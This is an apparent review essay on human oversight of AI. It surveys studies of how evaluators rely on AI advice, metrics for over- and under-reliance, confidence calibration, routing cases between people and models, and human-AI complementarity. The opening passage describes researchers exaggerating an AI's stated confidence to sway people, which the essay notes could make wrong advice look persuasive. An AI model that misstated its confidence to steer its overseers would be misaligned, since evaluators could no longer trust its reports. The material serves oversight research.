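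The researchers collected several thousand of these responses and trained one small neural network to predict when people would move their marker and another to predict how far. People moved it about half the time. The researchers then used the networks to simulate people and searched for the distortion of the advice that would produce the best final answers. The distortion could change how confident the advice looked but not which answer it favoured. The best distortion made the advice look much more confident, even when the original was barely more confident than a coin flip.

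They then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly gave each person the original or the exaggerated advice. On nearly all the tasks, final accuracy and confidence in the correct answer were higher with the exaggerated advice. In a repeat with British participants, the exaggerated advice led to accuracy 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities than the original advice did.

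Exaggerating the AI's confidence probably helped because the advice was usually better than people's own answers and they gave it too little weight. It helped more on tasks where the advice was more accurate. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' theoretical analysis, it is better to understate the AI's confidence when people give advice too much weight.

The method poses a danger for oversight because it makes wrong advice look more confident too. In the researchers' model of human behaviour, people were most likely to move their marker when the advice was confidently wrong. The method improved accuracy, but it may not have improved the pair's calibration, which the researchers didn't report. Someone who went from being 70% sure and right 70% of the time to being 95% sure and right 80% of the time would do better on both of the study's measures but become 15 points overconfident.

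Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They also didn't test experts, or follow people long enough to see whether they would learn to discount the exaggeration. But they did show that the most honest scores don't always lead to the most accurate decisions.

### No rule is safe without a joint record

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that combining calibrated forecasts is not safe in general, even when a fixed rule does it and human psychology plays no part. They consider two or more perfectly calibrated forecasters who each give a probability on a yes-or-no question, and a rule that turns those probabilities into a single yes or no. They call the rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate forecaster.

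Doing at least as well as the least accurate forecaster is a weak requirement, but the only rules guaranteed to meet it are those that always follow the same forecaster, except when another is completely certain. (A rule may also break that forecaster's 50–50 ties either way, which doesn't affect accuracy.) Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident forecaster can all do worse than every forecaster alone.

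Suppose an evaluator and an AI each rate 1,000 outputs as either 80% or 40% likely to be sound. Both say 80% for 400 outputs, of which 380 are sound, and both say 40% for another 400, of which 180 are sound. They disagree about the remaining 200. The evaluator gives the higher rating to 100 of these and the AI gives it to the other 100, but only 20 in each group are sound. Both are perfectly calibrated, because 400 of the 500 outputs that each rates at 80% are sound, as are 200 of the 500 that each rates at 40%. If each accepts the outputs they rate above 50% and rejects the rest, each is right about 700.

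If the pair follows whichever party is more confident, it accepts all 200 outputs they disagree about, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. Averaging has the same effect, because the average is 60%. But only 40 of the 200 are sound, so both rules get 640 outputs right. The correct policy is to reject whenever the two disagree, which gets 760 right, but the pair couldn't learn this from either party's own record. In other situations with equally well-calibrated forecasters, rejecting whenever they disagree would be the wrong policy.

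The proof is similar. For each forecaster, Peng and colleagues find probabilities at which the rule overrules that forecaster, and build a situation in which the rule does worse than that forecaster and no better than any of the others. Combining these situations produces one in which the rule does worse than all of them. This can happen because a forecaster who is calibrated overall may not be calibrated once we know what the others said. In the example, an 80% rating is right 80% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when the other party says 40%.

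Certainty is an exception because a calibrated forecaster who says 100% is always right, whatever anyone else thinks, while a 95% forecast carries no such guarantee. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest one workable arrangement in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors.

The theorem also does not apply if the two members' errors are independent of each other, or if the pair has data on how both members' forecasts and the truth vary together. Nobody can guarantee that a person's errors are independent of an AI's, so the pair needs the data. That data would come from testing the pair, not from testing the model alone.

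The theorem is about the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary rules fail in practice. It also applies only to rules that take no input except the probabilities, whereas an evaluator who reads the AI's reasons or runs the code has more information.

### Merging an answer with a probability

Peng and colleagues studied accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues studied whether the pair's forecasts are calibrated when the person and the model are each calibrated. They assume that each is calibrated for some way of grouping cases, though not necessarily the same one, and that the person gives an answer without a probability.

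Under these assumptions, the best possible combination preserves the model's calibration but not the person's. The formula uses the model's full probability, so it keeps every distinction the model makes between groups of cases. But an evaluator who is privately 55% sure that an output is sound and one who is 95% sure may both answer "sound", and the formula has no way to separate the two answers. If the model's probability is also the same in both cases, the pair will be underconfident about one and overconfident about the other.

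The errors of 0.09 and 0.14 come from a simulation in which the model sorted cases into four groups, the person sorted them into four different groups, and the true probability depended on both. For cases in the model's third group, the true probability ranged from 31% to 88%, depending on the person's group. The person's answer only partly indicated which group that was. When the model's and person's groups overlapped, the model's probability provided some of the missing information, which is why the error fell from 0.14 to 0.09.

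That combination was the best possible because the researchers fitted it to joint records of answers and outcomes. Without such records, one could use the Bayes' rule calculation described earlier. It also loses the person's calibration, and it keeps the model's only if the person's information and the model's are independent once we know the true answer. When both use the same evidence, the formula counts it twice.

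The double counting persists even with the best possible model. In the earlier example, the formula raised the AI's 80% to 92% after the evaluator's approval, which was wrong if the evaluator had only echoed the AI. The increase is equally wrong if the two judged the same code separately and 80% was already the exact chance that the code was sound, because the evaluator's approval then adds no information. A combination fitted to joint records can avoid this mistake by giving the evaluator's judgment no weight.

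Nalisnick and colleagues therefore predicted that improving the model's calibration should reliably improve the Bayes combination if the person and the model have independent information, but not if they share the same information.

The researchers tested the shared case on ImageNet-16H, a dataset of 28,997 attempts by 145 people to sort images into 16 categories. They made one image-recognition model's probabilities more or less extreme, which changed its calibration without changing its top-ranked answers. For each image, they then combined each version's forecast with a randomly drawn human answer. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined forecasts by accuracy, expected calibration error or logarithmic score. Results were similar on CIFAR-10H, a second dataset of human image labels.

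For the independent case they used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with notes on each patient. The model saw only the images. In place of people, the researchers used four other programs with access to different information:

- For a "person" who knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model gave the best combined forecasts on all three measures.
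- For a "person" who saw the same images as the model, accuracy was highest with the *worst*-calibrated version of the model, and the other two measures were best with the fifth-best.
- For a "person" with both the images and the notes, the third-best version of the model worked best.
- The remaining "person" used a weaker image program, and again the best-calibrated model did not give the best-calibrated combination.

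These tests used a formula to merge separate judgements, so they don't show what happens in oversight when an evaluator reads an AI's advice and changes their mind. The people in ImageNet-16H never saw the model's answer, and the HAM10000 test used stand-ins instead of real people.

### Changing the assumptions

Real evaluators aren't perfectly calibrated, even for coarse groups of cases. To see how much this matters, the researchers corrupted the simulated people's answers in the skin-lesion test, replacing 10% to 30% with random wrong answers in some runs and 20% or 40% with one fixed diagnosis in others. The prediction still held in 55 of 56 comparisons. The exception was the weaker image program at the highest noise level, when its answers may have carried little information to double count.

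Dropping the assumption that the person gives only an answer might matter more. Asking the same person many times would gradually reveal the probability behind their answers, though few evaluators could judge the same code ten times without remembering it. Asking for a probability directly is easier, but Nalisnick and colleagues leave combinations that use people's miscalibrated probabilities to future work. A third option is to calibrate the model on the groups that the person can distinguish. This is close to the remedy that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, and it also needs joint records.

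### What a router needs to know

Routing avoids the problem of merging, but the router must then choose well between the person and the model. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it makes the best choices only if it can tell, for each case, whether the person's chance of being right is above or below the model's confidence. It doesn't need to know the person's exact chance. They recommend giving the router the model's probabilities as an input, which most such systems don't do.

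Routing becomes harder as the evaluator becomes more expert. If the evaluator is excellent on some narrow kinds of code and poor on others that look similar, the router has to tell those kinds apart. In the extreme, it would have to capture so much of the evaluator's expertise that the evaluator might no longer be necessary.

A router may be unable to make the best choices if the evaluator uses information that the router doesn't have. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time on a certain kind of code. The evaluator knows the project's history in half the cases, and is right 95% of the time in those cases and 45% of the time in the rest. The evaluator averages 70%, so the router always picks the model and is right 75% of the time. A router that could detect when the evaluator knew the history would be right 85% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore regard merging as the more natural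 choice when a person holds a lot of private information.

Routing can also upset the calibration of the answers left to the model. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers on two equally common kinds of output, and is right 90% of the time on one kind and 70% on the other. It is calibrated over both kinds combined. If the router sends the first kind to a person, the model's remaining 80% forecasts will be right only 70% of the time. Testing the routed pair would catch this problem, which testing the model on all the outputs would miss.

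### When the model's calibration still helps

The skin-lesion results support the view that calibrating the model is still worthwhile. When the simulated person's information was separate from the model's, the best-calibrated model was the best partner every time, even with heavy noise or bias in the person's answers. An evaluator is in a similar position when they know how a customer will use a piece of software and the model has seen only the code. The model's probability summarises evidence that the evaluator doesn't have, so any error in that probability directly affects the combined forecast.

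Calibration is also a useful starting point for the more demanding methods. Human-aligned calibration is ordinary calibration done separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined, badly calibrated scores also tended to be badly aligned.

The reply is weaker for the cases that matter most for scalable oversight. A highly capable model may have read everything the evaluator has read, so the evaluator has less separate information to contribute. These cases are closer to the shared-information tests, in which the best-calibrated model wasn't the best partner. Evaluators may still know things the model doesn't about what they want the software to do, but how much will vary by task.

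A developer could check whether the model is calibrated at each level of the evaluators' confidence by asking evaluators for their confidence before showing them the model's. This would take far more data than an ordinary calibration test. With three levels for the evaluators and ten for the model, 300 judgements would give an average of 10 per combination, too few to tell miscalibration from chance.

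## Do people rely on AI advice when they should, and how is that measured?

Records of people working with AI can also show whether people follow advice when they should. To collect them, researchers usually have a person answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change the answer. Comparing the first answer, the advice and the final answer with the reference answer shows whether the advice corrected a mistake, caused one or made no difference.

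Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 pieces of code as sound or faulty, and the AI gives its own verdict on each.

| Evaluator's first verdict | AI's verdict | Pieces of code | Final verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 0 |

The evaluator was right 700 times before seeing the advice and 780 times afterwards, so the advice helped. But the AI alone was right 800 times, so the evaluator would have done better by accepting every verdict it gave.

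### Measures of reliance

The simplest measures don't take into account whether the AI's answer is correct. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which is 86% here (860 of 1,000). In 700 of those 860 cases, the person and the AI agreed from the start. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, so it excludes those 700 cases. It is 53% here (160 of 300).

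High agreement with an AI doesn't show that people rely on it appropriately, or that it influenced their decisions. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the studies differed in how appropriate the clinicians' reliance was and how much the AI had influenced them. Asking people how much they rely on an AI also can't replace observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice (r = 0.425).

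We can check whether following the advice was wise by calculating final accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The evaluator above was right in 90% of cases when the AI was right (720 of 800) and in 30% when it was wrong (60 of 200). *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the corresponding error rates, under-reliance (10% here) and over-reliance (70%). The 70% is misleading, though, because the evaluator had already made 100 of those 140 errors before seeing the advice.

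Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by counting only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people rightly switch to the AI's answer:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%$$

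Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they rightly keep their own:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%$$

Ideally both would be 100%. The shortfall in RAIR is underreliance and the shortfall in RSR is overreliance, so this evaluator's underreliance and overreliance are both 40%.

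The two rates should be read together, because always switching gives a perfect RAIR and never switching gives a perfect RSR. In a disagreement, the evaluator switched 60% of the time when the AI was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone with no such ability would switch equally often in both cases, so their RAIR and RSR would add up to 100%.

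A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists several labels that researchers use for the same outcomes. When someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, the switch is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Overreliance figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

### How much the pair could gain

The two kinds of disagreement also determine how much the person and the AI could gain from working together. The correction share, 10% in the example, is the share of items that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, so the person could correct the AI. The spoiling share, 20% in the example, is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong, so the person would spoil a right answer by overruling the AI.

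If someone always knew whether to believe the person or the AI, the pair would fail only where both were wrong. The pair's accuracy would then be 90%, which is the oracle ceiling. This ceiling equals the AI's accuracy plus the correction share, or the person's accuracy plus the spoiling share.

For yes-or-no verdicts, if the person never abandons a verdict that the AI shares, the pair's advantage over the AI alone is

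$$\text{correction share} \times \text{RSR} \; - \; \text{spoiling share} \times (1 - \text{RAIR})$$

In the example this is 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.40, or −2 percentage points. The evaluator rescued 60 verdicts and spoiled 80.

An evaluator who uses AI advice has a harder time matching the accuracy of the AI alone as the AI gets better. Suppose a new AI is right 95% of the time, while the evaluator is still right 70% of the time and can correct the AI on 2% of items. The AI is then right and the evaluator wrong on 27% of items (the spoiling share). Even if the evaluator never gave up a right answer, they would have to accept the AI's advice on at least 93% of those items to match the AI alone.

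The ceiling applies only when the person chooses between two existing answers. On questions with more than two options, disagreeing with the AI might lead the person to a correct answer that neither had given. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measures because they regard them as collaboration rather than reliance.

### Following the AI too rarely, or in the wrong cases

These rates are calculated with hindsight, but the evaluator had to choose without knowing who was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker sees the case and both recommendations, and knows how often each party is right in similar cases.

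Suppose 100 of the 300 disagreements concern parts of the software that the evaluator knows well, and the evaluator is right in 80 of them. The other 200 concern unfamiliar code, and the AI is right in 180 of those. A rational evaluator would keep their own verdict on the familiar code and follow the AI on the rest. They would then be right in 260 of the 300 disagreements, which brings the total to 860 correct verdicts, or 86%. The oracle ceiling is 90% because an oracle would also get the remaining 40 disagreements right, which the evaluator has no way to identify.

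The real evaluator got 780 verdicts right, 80 fewer than the ideal. Guo and colleagues split this loss in two by calculating how well someone could do with the same switching rate, which they call the reliance level. The evaluator followed the AI in 160 disagreements, when the ideal was 200. Someone who followed it in the best 160 would get 828 right. The evaluator therefore lost 32 right verdicts by following the AI too rarely (reliance loss) and another 48 by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

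Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that collaboration could have added. Here that is 60, because the AI, which does better alone than the human, gets 800 right and the rational decision-maker gets 860. The losses are therefore 32/60 and 48/60, or 0.53 and 0.80.

Separating the losses clears up a contradiction in earlier research. When a team does worse than its AI, researchers tend to conclude that people rely on the AI too little. Yet by the usual measures, most of the damage in the same experiments often seems to come from accepting wrong advice. The same contradiction appears in the example, where the over-reliance rate is 70% and the under-reliance rate is 10%, although the evaluator followed the AI too rarely. The losses also have different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct their overall level of reliance, but they may need other help to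 recognise the cases where it is wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve results, which Bansal and colleagues blamed on overreliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

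In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would barely have improved on the AI alone. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI complement each other.

The discrimination losses may be overstated. Almost every case in these experiments was unique, so nobody could calculate the true odds for similar cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, equivalent to the oracle ceiling, that assumes the right choice in each case is knowable. People may have had no way to identify some of those choices. The researchers confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative method that groups similar cases.

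### Good reliance with bad confidence

All of these measures use only the person's verdicts, so they can't detect overconfidence. Suppose the evaluator learns to make the rational choice every time, so they switch at the right rate and in the right cases, and 86% of their verdicts are right. If they report 97% confidence in each verdict, they are still 11 points overconfident. The original evaluator could report 78% confidence in every verdict and be calibrated on average, even though poor choices made 80 verdicts wrong that would otherwise have been right.

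The gap matters most when the person and the AI agree. In the table, they agreed on 700 verdicts, and 600 of those (about 86%) were right. An evaluator whose confidence rises to 99% whenever the AI agrees would be 13 points overconfident about most of their work. RAIR and RSR leave out these cases because the evaluator had no conflicting advice to accept or reject. But these cases include the 100 shared errors, which nobody is likely to check again. This is the best reason I can see for measuring the pair's calibration as well as its reliance.

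We can't work out someone's confidence from their decisions either. Fogliato and colleagues ran the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. They asked people for both the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule linked the two answers, and people did better on the probabilities than on the predictions. An oversight test should therefore ask for both.

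### Can people tell good advice from bad?

The best-known failure of reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when one's own knowledge or other evidence contradicts it. People also do the opposite and stick with their first answer. Campagner et al. found both patterns among clinicians.

Participants in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues mostly kept their own answers. The researchers asked 200 people to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI was a simple text classifier that was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it would be right about half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw highlighted words that had influenced it.

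Without the highlighting, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means people switched in 29.6% of cases when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, which is about what we'd expect if they had chosen at random when to switch. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but I think people kept their right answers mainly because they kept most of their answers.

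With the highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%, so people became a little more discriminating. The increase in correct switching was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy was 56.3%, not significantly higher than that of people working alone.

Other explanations seem to make people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging its advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples alongside the advice had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features had mattered, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

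A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a similar pattern. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also didn't detect a difference in how explanations affected people's reliance on right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If most advice is right, people can raise their appropriate reliance score just by following more of it.

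### When the AI misstates its confidence

If people can't judge the advice itself, they might use the AI's stated confidence to decide when to follow it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when that confidence is too high or too low. They asked 126 people whether each of a series of photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got about 65% right. The "AI" was a script of prepared answers, and 70% of its answers were right for every group. Its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

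Participants did ten practice photos and then 30 more, without learning whether any of their answers were right. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised the opposite problem. Even so, people changed their answer to the AI's more often when the AI was more confident. This adoption rate was 70% with the overconfident AI, 57% with the calibrated one and 40% with the underconfident one.

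The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answers during practice.

| AI's average confidence | Recognised miscalibration, without help | Recognised miscalibration, with help | Accuracy gain from advice, without help | Accuracy gain from advice, with help |
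|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The help made people far better at recognising the problem but hardly improved their answers. With the overconfident AI, they accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy hadn't changed. They seem to have treated a warning about the AI's confidence as a warning about its answers. They needed to subtract about ten points from each stated confidence, which few people are likely to do without practice.

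Vodrahalli and colleagues improved people's accuracy by exaggerating the AI's confidence, which appears to conflict with these results. But they tuned the exaggeration to people's responses, whereas Li and colleagues shifted the AI's average confidence by ten points and used an AI only slightly better than the participants. So a calibrated AI looks like the safer default, even if a carefully chosen distortion sometimes does better.

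Li and colleagues measured how often people switched answers and how accurate they were, but not how confident they were in each final answer. Their results therefore show that an AI's miscalibration harms the pair's decisions, but not how much it harms the pair's calibration.

### What models know and what users think they know

Chatbots often answer without giving a percentage, so users have to infer their confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. The study measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users didn't see. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 questions. For each question, they read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer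 was right, which is close to the probability that an oversight test would record.

With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. People were also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability, but most of it didn't reach users.

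People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

The wording of that phrase did help. People were less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that chooses the phrase to match its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two matched. With these responses, people were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

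Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. The participants weren't experts, so they may not have been able to find a better answer even when they knew the model's was probably wrong. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

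Here calibration improved but decisions didn't, which is the reverse of the evaluator who relies on advice well but is overconfident. Better calibration could still be valuable in oversight, because an evaluator can hold back a doubtful output without knowing how to fix it. A test that forces people to choose an answer doesn't measure this benefit.

There are two reasons not to apply the figures directly to current systems. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The researchers also selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected the models to be as accurate as they are in everyday use would have looked overconfident on these questions. That could explain some of the calibration error, but not why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

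### Training the person's confidence

People can also rely on AI advice poorly because they misjudge their own accuracy. They may dismiss good advice if they are overconfident, or give up a right answer if they are underconfident. Ma and colleagues investigated this in three studies in which people guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first study, 94 people judged 20 profiles with advice from a simple statistical model that was right 75% of the time and well calibrated. People whose own confidence was worse calibrated showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.40. Showing participants the model's confidence made them more sceptical of its advice in general, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, so accuracy didn't improve.

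The second study removed the AI and tested three ways of improving calibration in 241 people. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another group bet coins on their answers, and a third practised on 20 profiles with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Explaining and practising reduced calibration error compared with no training, but betting didn't. Untrained people were worse calibrated than the explaining and practice groups but rated their own confidence as more appropriate, so evaluators' opinions of their own calibration are a poor guide to it.

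In the third study, 57 people received the feedback training before working with the AI, and 60 did not. The training reduced the calibration error of people's first answers, as intended. But trained people switched to the AI's answer about as often as untrained people did, and they were no more accurate in the cases where they had initially disagreed with it. The training did make them side more often with the more confident party, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right in that case. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, trained people made more errors than untrained people.

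Unlike untrained people, trained people ended up more accurate than the AI. But they already averaged 78% before seeing any advice, compared with the AI's 75%, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy. The training gave them 20 extra profiles with the right answers, so they may have become better at the task itself. That would also explain why their under-reliance fell, since people who start with fewer wrong answers have fewer to leave uncorrected. I therefore think the study is better evidence that people's confidence can be trained than that such training improves their reliance on AI.

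Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance. These interface features interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before the advice appears. However, Ma and colleagues note that people liked using such systems less. In their own second study, people who had to argue against their own answers found the task more complex and mentally demanding. Evaluators who review outputs all day might well skip such a step if they could.

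Cognitive forcing also complicates measurement, because calculating RAIR and RSR requires a first answer from the person, and asking for one is itself a kind of cognitive forcing. Reliance may therefore look better in a test than in ordinary work, where the AI's opinion is often on the screen from the start. The size of this effect is unclear. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who judged before seeing the AI's advice and people who saw it immediately, though Guo and colleagues question whether the two groups were as similar as this result suggests.

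The AIs in the experiments by Schemmer, Li and Ma were a text classifier, a script and a simple statistical model. Unlike current models, none could hold a conversation, run a test or defend a wrong answer. No one seems to have repeated the studies by Li or Ma with a current model. But newer work, including *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, has also found that people fail to distinguish good advice from bad, so the failure isn't just a product of the older systems. Experiments in which the AI gives only verdicts and percentages can't show whether a capable model's arguments make the failure worse.

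### Judging one's own performance after using AI

Some studies ask people how well they did overall instead of how sure they were of each answer. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two such experiments with about 500 participants in total. People did better with ChatGPT than without it but overestimated how well they had done. According to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, an article about the research, AI users typically thought they had solved about 17 of the 20 problems when they had solved about 13.

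If those figures are right, AI users overestimated their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. People can therefore perform better with AI while judging their own performance less accurately, and a developer who measured only accuracy would have counted the AI as a clear success. A single guess about the total can't measure discrimination, which is whether people felt less sure of the problems they got wrong.

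Relying on AI may also distort people's view of what they can do without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it and didn't recognise the decline. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that people who routinely hand work to AI and rarely evaluate themselves show small to moderate declines in awareness of their own thinking and in the accuracy of their judgements. It names a lack of feedback as one cause.

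Evaluators could easily end up in the same position, since they often never learn whether an output they approved was faulty. An evaluator who has lost some skill without noticing would trust their own checks too much, and would be overconfident whenever those checks agreed with the AI. Periodically testing evaluators without AI on cases with known answers would reveal the decline and give them the feedback they otherwise lack.

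## Do people and AI judge better together than apart?

Testing evaluators without AI also shows what the AI adds. A pair can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, as the evaluator in the earlier example did. Complementarity means that the pair does better than either alone, which pairs fail to do in most experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If a test's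 standard deviation were 10 points, the gain would be 6.4 points and the shortfall 2.3.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, and it beat the people by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues found both outcomes using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On photos of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

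Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic, since a person who is weaker than the AI has more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Either way, the result is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI is stronger than the person overseeing it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better party alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as an evaluator does when accepting or rejecting an output. They did slightly better when creating something (+0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input,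 so the analysis provides little evidence about routing.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new papers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall therefore persists with much more capable AI, although the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that it has grown.

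The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 results, because fewer than a tenth of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so we don't know how many errors the agents made.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes the pessimistic reading of the 2024 figures. It reanalyses the same 74 papers and notes that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when participants got feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. This finding is tentative because it comes from comparing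 different experiments rather than varying the feedback within one. If it holds up, ordinary oversight is at a disadvantage, because evaluators often aren't told whether their judgments were right.

### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Even if an AI is better than people overall, people may be better on some cases. A router can use this if the AI's confidence shows which cases those are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the idea at Google DeepMind on the real oversight task of checking whether AI-written sentences are true.

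The researchers used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference answer. The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same job. The model split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict among the correctly formatted attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave that verdict.

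The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 people in the first experiment, who had no particular skill in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

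People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences they decided, but those were only 15% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points. The gain depended on the AI being less accurate when it was less confident, and on people's accuracy falling less than the AI's on the same sentences. If people had been no more accurate than the AI on those sentences, routing would have gained nothing, however well calibrated the AI was.

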